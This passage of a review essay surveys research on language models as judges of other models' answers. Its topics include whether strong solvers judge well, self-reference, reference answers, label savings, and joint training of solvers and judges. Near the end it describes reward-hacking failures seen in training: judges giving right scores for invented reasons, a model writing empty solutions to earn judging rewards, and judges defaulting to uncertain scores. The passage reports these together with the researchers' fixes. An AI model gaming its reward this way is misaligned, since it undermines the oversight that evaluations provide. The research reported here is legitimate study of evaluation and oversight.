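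Their evidence is less clear-cut than that. The correlation between knowledge and judging averaged 0.62 on one set of requests and 0.68 on another. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study was too small to tell a fairly strong link from chance. Even so, Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, scored highest on a test of knowledge in Korean but was the worst judge of Korean requests. Scores for following instructions had no significant correlation with judging. The closest thing to performing the task here is behaving safely, and GPT-OSS-20B did that well but was a poor judge of requests containing new slang.

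A judge that can solve the primes problem has the standard it needs, because the answer is 13/18 for everybody. But whether a request is unsafe depends on somebody's policy. Alloula and colleagues' basic policy allows neutral questions about self-harm, such as where to find resources on it, while a stricter version forbids any mention of the subject. A judge that knows a great deal about self-harm can still give the wrong verdict if it applies the wrong policy.

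The judges often applied the wrong policy. When Alloula and colleagues changed the rules, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on one set of requests, but they changed only about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the basic one, which suggests they relied on the idea of safety they had learned in training. When the researchers kept the same rules but relabelled "safe" and "unsafe" as two numbered categories, the judges became more than twice as responsive to changes in the rules. So they could follow the rules better than their safety verdicts suggested.

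The lack of a single right answer seems to explain the weak link better than the choice of ability test does, though nobody has tested this directly by varying only whether a task has one. Zhou and colleagues measured how well models solved the same problems they judged, while Alloula and colleagues used general tests, which should be poorer predictors. However, *To Jev or Not to Jev* also used general scores and found a very strong correlation.

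### When the better performer is wrong

A judge that learns to expect good work from good performers may be least useful when one of them fails. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, using eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and three sets of maths problems. The judge saw two answers and had to decide whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was right.

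Qwen2.5-72B was the best solver, but the smaller Qwen2.5-14B judged more accurately on all three sets (89%, 72% and 62%, against 85%, 69% and 58%).

When exactly one of the two answers was right, judges usually picked it if it came from the stronger performer, and Llama-3.1-70B sometimes did so almost 100% of the time. Accuracy was often below 20% when the right answer came from the weaker performer. The difference in ability between the two performers explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

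Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models have a more convincing style. As evidence, they trained simple programs to predict judges' verdicts from the choice of words or the order of parts of speech. These programs were right 70–75% of the time without following the mathematics. But that doesn't show that judges rely on style. If strong models write in a recognisable way and are usually right, a program could partly predict verdicts from style even if the judge checked only the mathematics.

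The judges may also have made the same mistakes as the stronger performer. Questions that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong are unusual, and some of them probably mislead capable models in general. A capable judge that is misled in the same way will prefer the wrong answer even if it is plainly written. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment, such as rewriting the weaker model's answers in the stronger model's style.

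Whatever its cause, a preference for the stronger model helps a judge tell which of two models is better overall, but not which of their answers to a particular question is better. Over a whole set of problems, the verdicts of the four largest models always identified the better of two performers. They helped little in choosing between two answers to the same question. Even the best judge of the four raised accuracy by an average of only 0.9 points over always using the better performer's answer. Having the judge answer the question too, and taking a majority vote among the three answers, worked at least as well on average.

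### How much labelling a judge can save

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that may be better at the task than any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much a judge can help in this situation. It considers a developer who wants to know what share of a performer's answers are right. Expert labels are reliable but expensive, while a judge's verdicts are cheap.

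Relying on the judge alone can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. Each question has only one wrong answer, so a model that misses any of those 20 gives the same answer as the judge. A therefore agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on 85, so A gets the higher score even though B has more correct answers.

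A small number of expert labels can correct this kind of bias:

1. The judge marks a large number of answers, which gives a first estimate of the share that are right.
2. Experts label a small random sample that the judge has also marked, which shows how far the judge overrates or underrates the performer.
3. The developer subtracts this bias from the first estimate.

The reading judge, for example, accepts 74% of the answers of a performer that is right 60% of the time. The expert sample would show that it overrates this performer by about 14 points. More verdicts make the first step more precise, but the second step is only as precise as the expert sample allows. A refined version of the method gives the judge more or less weight depending on how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only these verdicts and labels can be more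 precise, and that each expert label becomes worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. For the reading judge and this performer, ρ² is 0.20 and the result is 1.25. With the judge's help, 100 expert labels are as good as 125.

Suppose a performer gets 90 out of 100 answers right and the judge is no more accurate, so at least 10 of its verdicts are wrong. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. A judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate, but its verdicts don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

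Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, ρ² can't be higher than 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the performer's answers. The judge can then save at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives.

In practice it usually saved less. On a large test of general knowledge, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges, each label was worth more than two only when these leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, each label was worth less than two for all six models it judged. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but a label was still worth no more than two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

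The limit applies to estimating a performer's average score. A judge that saves few labels there could still be useful for finding individual mistakes. With the judge that has 10 false alarms, for example, experts would have to check only 20 answers to find all 10 errors. The limit also depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are, not on how well it does the task. Where judging is much easier than performing, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, a model that is worse at the task can still have more accurate verdicts than the performer's answers. It can then save more than half of the labels.

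## Does solving the question first help the judge?

Models that solve more problems tend to be better judges, but this doesn't show whether a judge should attempt a question before reading the performer's answer. Judges score far higher on questions they can solve, but much of that difference comes from how researchers calculate the scores, so it is weaker evidence for attempting the question first than it seems.

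### Why judges look better on questions they can solve

Lin and colleagues had 11 models from 2024 and 2025 answer questions from 21 tasks, then judge three other models' answers to the same questions. On the three main sets of questions, every judge scored higher on questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on those it had got wrong.

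These are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. An F1 score goes up when more of the answers are right, even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores 2*x* / (1 + *x*), where *x* is the share of right answers. That is 89% if 80% of the answers are right, and 33% if 20% are. So a judge with no skill could produce Llama's two scores.

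The 80% and 20% are invented, but a difference in that direction is likely, because questions that are easy for the judge are usually easy for the performers too. The judges were also lenient, on average accepting a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right.

The same problem affects a result with a newer model. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve maths problems and also find the first wrong step in existing solutions. Both models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate at finding it on problems they had solved correctly than on the rest. But on the harder problems, GPT-5 recognised 87% of the error-free solutions and located only 7% of the errors, so its accuracy depended mostly on the share of solutions that had no errors.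 If that share was about 79% for the problems it solved and about 21% for the rest, the difference alone would explain why it scored 70.5% on the first group and 24.6% on the second.

### Taking the mix of answers into account

Lin and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third has been taken into account. For each question, they recorded three yes-or-no facts:

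- S: the judge solved the question.
- V: the judge's verdict was correct.
- R: the performer's answer was right.

The partial correlation between S and V, with R taken into account, is

(r_SV − r_SR × r_VR) / √((1 − r_SR²) × (1 − r_VR²)),

where r_SV is the ordinary correlation between S and V, and so on. Suppose solving and judging have a correlation of 0.5, but solving also has a correlation of 0.5 with the performer being right, and correct verdicts have one of 0.6 with it. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.75 × 0.64), or 0.29. Nearly half of the original link came from the mix of answers.

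Across 11 judges and three sets of questions, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That goes too far, because a small correlation between yes-or-no facts can hide a large difference. Suppose a judge can solve half of the questions, and its verdicts are correct on 85% of those and 60% of the rest. Most people would call that 25-point gap large, but the correlation is only 0.28, close to the highest values on MMLU-Pro. Being able to solve a question seems to help, though much less than the raw scores suggest.

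### Solving before seeing the answer

In these tests, the ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the question step by step, but it also included the performer's answer, so the judge could follow that answer instead of working independently. With self-reference, the judge writes its own answer before it sees the performer's.

With self-reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. Lin and colleagues recommend the method partly because these higher correlations let developers choose a judge by how well it answers questions.

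But a higher correlation doesn't mean higher accuracy. A judge of true-or-false questions might accept an answer only if it matches its own. Its verdict is then correct exactly when its own answer is correct, so the correlation between the two is 1. But if it solves only half of the questions, only half of its verdicts are correct, which is no better than chance.

Some of the largest increases came from tasks close to this extreme. In the sets taken from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the performer decides which of two chatbot replies is better or calls a tie. With only three possible answers, a judge that relies on its own answer will usually grade the performer correctly if that answer is right and incorrectly if it is wrong. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.93 on the writing questions and from 0.28 to 0.57 on MMLU-Pro.

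When a judge had solved an MMLU-Pro question, self-reference made it much better at catching wrong answers, with scores on these answers rising from 46–75% to 78–97% across the judges. But its judging got worse when its own answer was wrong. Overall, self-reference beat the ordinary prompt only for judges that could solve more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between sets of questions.

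### The solve-to-judge gap

A judge can also solve a question when asked to, but fail to use that ability when judging answers to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this the solve-to-judge gap in *S2J*. They gave 12 judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Averaged over three test sets, the judges picked the wrong answer on 14% to 37% of the questions they could solve, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

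In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of *y* = *f*(*x*) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, but as a judge it praised a solution that wrongly halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and rejected the one that reached 10.

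Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models being worse at solving questions while judging. Their figures for overall accuracy also let us work out how the judges did on questions they couldn't solve. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, none of the 12 judges picked the right answer more than about 54% of the time when it couldn't solve the question. The best judge, RM-R1 (32 billion parameters), got 76% on questions it could solve and 48% on the rest. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so the mix of answers can't explain this difference, but the unsolved questions may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

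Maths was different, at least for the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It picked the right answer on 66% of the maths problems it could solve and about 68% of those it couldn't. Perhaps many of the wrong solutions contained mistakes that the judge could spot without solving the problem.

Sun and colleagues also put the true answer in the prompt. The six judges with 32 billion parameters then averaged 93–97%, and the six with 7 billion averaged 83–92%. Lacking the correct answer was therefore the main obstacle, but the smaller judges still made a fair number of mistakes even with it.

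### Rewarding a judge for solving as well

To narrow the gap, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the model was shown both answers, then wrote its own solution and gave a verdict. It earned 0.5 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict.

Tasks such as creative writing have no correct solution, so a separate scoring model rated the judge's own response and the two candidates. The judge earned the first half-point if its own response scored closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. If the scoring model ranked the two candidates in the wrong order, only the verdict counted.

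The researchers also trained copies of the model with only one half of the reward. The accuracy figures below come from a benchmark of answers that a program can check.

| Model rewarded for | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Solving only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdicts only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Solving and verdicts | 65.5% | 21.1% |

The full reward reduced the gap by 16.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 43%. Rewarding only the verdicts reduced it by 6.9 points, or 18%. Rewarding only the solutions made the model a worse judge than before, even though it practised on the same questions it had to judge.

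These results support having the judge attempt the question first, as long as it also learns to use its attempt. The comparison with the untrained model probably overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model wasn't told to solve the question first, and some of the gain may have come from that instruction. Rewarding the judge for solving the question as well as for its verdict raised accuracy by 3 points, a useful but modest improvement.

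### Giving the judge the answer

If a judge does badly because it doesn't know the answer, giving it the answer should help most on the questions it can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions, mostly on business and finance. Six models answered the questions, and three analysts marked each response using a reference solution written or corrected by people. Five of the models then judged the responses in three ways: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human reference.

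The study measures agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a judge agrees with the analysts 85% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.7. A kappa of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. These are the results for three of the judges when they compared a right answer with a wrong one:

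| Judge | Could it solve the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

All five judges did better with their own answers on questions they could solve, and worse on questions they couldn't. Each drop is small compared with its margin of error, so the fact that all five judges got worse is stronger evidence than the size of any one drop. The human reference made a much bigger difference. With it, GPT-4o judged responses to questions it couldn't solve almost as well as responses to those it could, so its earlier trouble came mostly from lacking the correct answer rather than from those responses being harder to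 assess.

The harm was less clear when judges marked one answer at a time. On questions GPT-4o couldn't solve, kappa was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.67 with the human reference.

A reference answer helps the judge because it is correct, whoever wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own answers, once verified by people, worked about as well as human-written ones. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the human ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Kappa fell to 0.21 with deliberately falsified references, lower than with no reference (0.46) or with answers to unrelated questions (0.50).

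Using unverified answers as references can therefore be worse than using none, and mistakes in them are common. MT-Bench came with GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 to be wrong or inconsistent. In one question, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0 and concluded that there was no triangle.

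A correct reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When marking single answers, Qwen2.5-7B had a kappa of 0.63 using human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 using its own answers as references. In pairwise judging, however, GPT-4o with its own answers was ahead, 0.64 to 0.56.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Giving a judge the answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges that were told to mark factual answers strictly by a reference answer, then replaced the true reference with a false one. A judge following its instructions should accept answers that match the false reference and reject the true answer.

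Many judges didn't grade by the reference answer they were given. When the false reference answers for science questions came from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. So the judges could follow the procedure, but tended to favor their own answer when it conflicted with the reference.

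Newer models and those that reason longer did much better on the same test. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's score fell to 49.3%, while that of a version that reasons at length before answering fell to 85.2%.

A judge is sometimes right to overrule a false reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o detected that the definitions of two retirement products had been swapped in a falsified reference, and it correctly accepted an answer that contradicted the reference. Overruling the reference becomes a problem when the judge's own knowledge is out of date. This tendency also means that a judge may use its own answer even if nobody has asked it to solve the question.

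References are less useful when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. For summaries of news articles, though, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. A good summary can differ from the reference in wording and content, so a mismatch is weak evidence of a mistake.

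### When solving first pays

A simple model shows why solving first helps some judges and hurts others. A hypothetical judge, called the solving judge, answers every question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. It needs two numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the judge solves the question.
- *c* is the probability that the judge and the performer give the same answer when both are wrong.

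Assume for now that the judge is equally likely to solve a question whether the performer got it right or wrong. Its balanced accuracy then follows in three steps:

1. A right answer matches the judge's own only if the judge is also right. The true positive rate is therefore *p*.
2. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it is wrong itself, which has probability 1 − *p*, and has made the same mistake, which has probability *c*. The true negative rate is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.
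3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (*p* + 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*) / 2.

The table compares this with the reading judge from the first section, which judges without solving.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading judge | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Solving judge, *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.3 | 60% | 88% | 74% |
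| Solving judge, *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| Solving judge, *p* = 0.9, *c* = 0.3 | 90% | 97% | 93.5% |

With *p* = 0.6, solving first is better than reading if the judge and performer rarely make the same mistake, and worse if they usually do. Solving first also changes which errors the judge makes. The reading judge accepts half of the wrong answers, while the solving judge in the second row rejects most of them but also rejects 40% of the right ones.

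If reading gives a balanced accuracy of *B*, solving first breaks even when

*p* = (2*B* − 1 + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

To match the reading judge, the solving judge has to solve about 54% of the questions if *c* is 0.3, and 67% if *c* is 0.8. Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold of about 50% on MMLU-Pro, but their result doesn't test the formula, because they measured F1 scores and their judges could accept answers that didn't match their own.

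The number of possible answers affects *c*. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1 and the solving judge's balanced accuracy is *p*. The solving judge then has to solve 70% of the questions to match the reading judge. Open questions allow more varied mistakes, but some are common because they are easy to make. In the primes problem, any two models that forget the case where both people pick 2, but otherwise count correctly, will both get 25/36.

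The assumption about *p* is usually too simple, because questions that are hard for the performer tend to be hard for the judge too. Suppose the performer is right 60% of the time, and the judge solves 75% of the questions the performer gets right but only 37.5% of the others. The judge still solves 60% overall. Compared with a judge that solves 60% of both groups, its balanced accuracy rises from 74% to 78% when *c* is 0.3, but falls from 64% to 62.5% when *c* is 0.8. Balanced accuracy therefore depends even more on whether the two models make the same mistakes when they find the same questions hard.

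A solving judge is a poor choice for overseeing a much better performer. If it can solve only 30% of the questions, it rejects 70% of the right answers, however well the performer explains them. With *c* at 0.3, its balanced accuracy is 54.5%. Even if right answers are easier to recognise than to find, it can't benefit from that.

Real judges are less rigid than the formula assumes. A strict solving judge does worse than a coin flip on questions it can't solve, as in the multiple-choice example in the previous section. But when GPT-4o judged single answers to such questions, its agreement with the analysts was somewhat better than chance, even with its own wrong answer as the reference. It must sometimes have recognised a right answer that didn't match its own, and the formula is too pessimistic for a judge that can do this.

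### Checking the answer before solving

How much solving first helps also depends on how well the judge does without it. When an answer is easy to check, as with the prime factors of 8,051, solving first only adds work and another chance to make a mistake.

Reading a solution works less well when something is missing, like the overlooked case in the primes problem. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested judges on worked solutions with a necessary step deleted. A small Gemma model did best, detecting 22% of them. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7%, compared with 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact. But the judges only had to say whether the answer followed, so accepting a solution was sometimes reasonable when the missing step was easy to fill in.

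A fresh attempt might expose such gaps, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns of this and recommends checks specific to the answer, such as whether its arithmetic is correct and whether it meets every condition in the problem. If the judge finds no concrete inconsistency, it should normally leave the answer unchanged.

The judging prompt in *ODSA* (2026), a system that combines several models' work on a problem, requires the judge to check an answer before solving the problem itself. The judge receives the final answer without the performer's reasoning and must assume the answer is wrong. It substitutes the answer back into the problem, looks for counterexamples and tests extreme cases. The judge solves the problem to confirm the answer only if the answer passes these checks.

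This order lets the judge reject many wrong answers without knowing the right one. But the last step brings back the solving judge's weakness, because if the judge insists on a match, it can't accept more right answers than it can find itself. When the judge is worse at the task than the performer, it makes more sense to treat a mismatch as a reason to recheck both answers than as proof that the performer is wrong.

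## Training by doing compared with training to judge

A judge might also benefit from having practised the task in training, whether or not it attempts the question itself before judging an answer. Comparing finished models can't test this well, because strong performers also differ from weak ones in size, age and training data. It is better to train one copy of a model to do the task and another to judge attempts at it, then give both the same work to judge.

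Comparing the two kinds of training has only recently become practical. Early judges were often separate models that gave a whole solution a single number. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) traces this type to Cobbe and colleagues (2021). Later judges, called generative verifiers, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to Chen and colleagues, developers first trained these on example judgments, then on pairs of better and worse judgments, and more recently by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That last method can train a solver and a judge in almost the same way.

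### One model, two kinds of practice

Chen and colleagues' solving and judging copies, introduced in the first section, were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on the same collection of maths problems, either to solve them or to judge its own solutions. The researchers prepared new judging examples at every step:

1. The current version of the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program marked them by their final answers.
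2. The researchers removed solutions that were garbled, too long or had no single final answer. They also dropped any problem that the model had got wrong every time, since it was probably too hard to learn from.
3. They drew the examples from many different problems, so that a few problems couldn't dominate.
4. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Without the last step, the judge could have earned easy rewards by always giving the more common verdict, which would be "wrong" early in training and "right" later. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accepting everything earns a reward only half the time, and the average reward equals balanced accuracy.

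Chen and colleagues then had all the copies judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Parameters | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) |
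| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) |

Averaged over the three sizes, training to solve made almost no difference to judging, while training to judge added 9.2 points. But the lead of the copy trained to judge over the copy trained to solve shrank as the models got larger, from 16.4 points to 10.5 and then to 0.7. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially as the 3-billion-parameter model became a worse judge after training to solve. Still, the 7-billion-parameter result is a good reason not to assume that larger models learn nothing about judging from solving.

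The smallest model is also a weak test, because the copy trained to solve problems improved so little at solving them that it couldn't have gained much judging ability from the training. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among its answers, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 52.2% before training to 54.2% after. Accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.5 points on two other sets and fell from 3.3% to zero on a 2025 school competition.

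### Learning to solve by judging

More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that the judging copies solved problems about as well as the solving copies. The table shows averages over six sets of maths problems. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Parameters | Accuracy: trained to solve | Accuracy: trained to judge | Length: trained to solve | Length: trained to judge |
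|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The 7-billion-parameter judging copy scored higher on MATH500, 74.7% to 70.9%, but much lower on the 2025 competition, 11.7% to 18.1%. It also used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to detect when a solution was going wrong, and so made fewer unnecessary checks.

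To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems. The models then had to continue from these faulty beginnings. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to solve did only slightly better. Practice at judging seems to have taught the model to spot errors in reasoning, although a model could also succeed by ignoring the faulty beginning and starting again.

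### How much of the practice was really judging?

The judging copy wrote the solutions that it judged, so it isn't purely an evaluator. It could also have solved each problem again before giving a verdict. This strategy was workable because the filtering left only problems that the model had solved at least once.

Rewarding a model for judging well could also train it to solve. The solving judge from the previous section accepts only answers that match its own. By the formula given there, solving another 10% of the questions raises its balanced accuracy by 6.5 points if it and the performer make the same mistake 30% of the time when both are wrong, and by 9 points if they do so 80% of the time. The average reward in Chen and colleagues' training equals balanced accuracy, so a model that judges this way gets a higher reward as it gets better at solving.

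Becoming better solvers probably doesn't fully explain why the judging copies improved as judges. If it did, the solving copies should have improved as judges by a similar amount, since they solved problems about as well. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters they didn't. The judging copies must have learned something more, perhaps how to spot errors or how to use their own solution when giving a verdict. Sun and colleagues found a gap between solving a question and judging answers to it, which makes the second explanation plausible.

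An experiment by Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, comes closer to pure training in judging. They trained Qwen3-8B to rate two solutions at a time from 0 to 10 and explain its ratings. The untrained model had written all the solutions beforehand, so the judge wrote none during training. Afterwards, it solved 78% of the problems in the 2024 school competition, up from 77%, and 68% in the 2025 competition, up from 66%. Each competition had 30 problems, so both gains amount to less than one problem. The model evidently kept its ability to solve but showed no sign of a large improvement, and Garg and colleagues didn't train a solving copy for comparison.

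### The same comparison in software

Maths answers are unusually easy for a program to mark, so it matters whether the result holds for other work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on bugs in real software, using a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model writes a patch to fix a bug and a test to check the patch. The test serves as the judge, accepting only patches that pass.

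Mohsin and colleagues first had the model imitate a selection of repair attempts, most of them good. They then trained two copies of it on the same bugs for the same number of steps. One copy was rewarded only for correct patches, and the other for both correct patches and good tests. A good test had to catch patches known to be wrong. Some of these were the model's own failed attempts, and others were patches with faults introduced by fixed rules or by Claude Opus 4.8. The reward also went down if the test gave the wrong result for the model's own patch.

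All the copies then judged the same collection of patches:

| Training | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Balanced accuracy | Bugs fixed in one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72% | 73% | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| Then rewarded for patches | 74% | 78% | 76% | 39.6% |
| Then rewarded for patches and tests | 80% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 43% |

Training to do the task improved judging by 3.5 points, and adding a reward for judging raised the gain to 11.2 points. The copy with the added reward was also better at fixing bugs. Its advantage as a judge is much larger than the 0.7 points Chen and colleagues found for their largest model, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the need for training in judging.

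Doing and judging aren't cleanly separated here either. The copy rewarded only for patches still wrote tests and saw whether its patches passed them, so it may have learned to write better tests in order to fix more bugs. No copy was trained only to judge. The jointly trained model did less well on wrong patches that other models had written in the ordinary way. It rejected 74% of these and accepted 78% of correct patches, for a balanced accuracy of 76%.

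Mohsin and colleagues also tested the original model and the jointly trained one in every combination of performer and judge. The original model fixed 31.9% of the bugs when it also did the judging, and 36.5% with the trained judge. The trained performer fixed 38.5% with the original judge and 43% with the trained one. The trained judge therefore added about 4.5 points whether it worked with the original performer or the one it had trained alongside.

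Other studies also found that training a model only to solve problems does little to improve its judging. Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B to solve hard maths problems until it stopped improving, and found it only marginally more useful as a judge of its own work than the original model. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only solutions made the judge slightly worse.

### When the reward ignores the reasoning

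Practice may transfer so poorly partly because it teaches only what the reward measures. A model rewarded for final answers can reach the right one through a faulty argument, and nothing in training corrects the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues therefore trained a model to judge proofs before they trained it to write them. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete and rigorous). The judge's reward depended on how close it came:

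reward = 1 − |judge's score − mathematician's score|.

A judge could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge to check whether the faults the first judge reported were real and justified its score. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the reports, as measured by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

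The proof writer began as a copy of the trained judge and was then trained with rewards for good proofs. As it improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and Shao and colleagues used them to train the judge further. From the second round on, the judge started from a model that could both write and judge proofs. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, when it could write and check many proofs for each problem. A model can therefore learn to judge first and still become a very strong performer. Shao and colleagues didn't train a model in the reverse order for comparison, so it is unknown whether learning to judge first works better.

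### Training one model for both jobs

If practice at judging helps with solving, training a model for both makes sense. Chen and colleagues alternated between periods of training on solving and on judging. Average solving accuracy was 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% after training on solving alone. Mixing both tasks into every training step worked less well, leaving the largest model at 37.2%, lower than with solving alone.

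*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, both to solve programming problems and to judge solutions. In training, this joint model made four attempts at each problem and used the rest of its budget to judge pairs of solutions, while a comparison model made eight attempts. Despite having half as much practice at solving, the joint model solved more problems on its first try, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on three benchmarks.

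They also tested whether it matters which solutions a model practises judging. One version judged solutions it had just written, and another judged solutions the model had written before training began. When each version later wrote several solutions to a problem and chose one, the version that had judged its new solutions scored higher on all three benchmarks. That fits the finding that better performers make mistakes that are harder to catch, since a judge trained on old solutions practises on mistakes the performer may no longer make. But the benchmarks scored only the chosen solution, so some of the advantage could have come from writing better solutions rather than judging them better.

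Joint training can also fail in ways that separate training can't. Singh and colleagues describe a loop in which the model writes empty solutions because they are easy to judge. It earns the judging reward by correctly calling them wrong, and gets worse at solving problems. They prevented this by using only pairs of solutions in which at least one was correct.

A second failure can affect any judge that gives scores instead of verdicts. Suppose the reward for a score *v* between 0 and 1 is *v* for a right solution and 1 − *v* for a wrong one. If a judge can't tell whether a solution is right, and the odds are even, it earns 0.5 on average whatever score it gives, so it can settle on giving everything 0.5. Singh and colleagues therefore gave a reward only when the score was within 0.2 of the truth. This forces the judge to choose a score near 0 or 1, but it also discourages the judge from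 expressing real uncertainty. Garg and colleagues instead used a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. A judge that estimates a 70% chance that a solution is right then does best by giving a rating that reflects that estimate.

### Judges that stop learning

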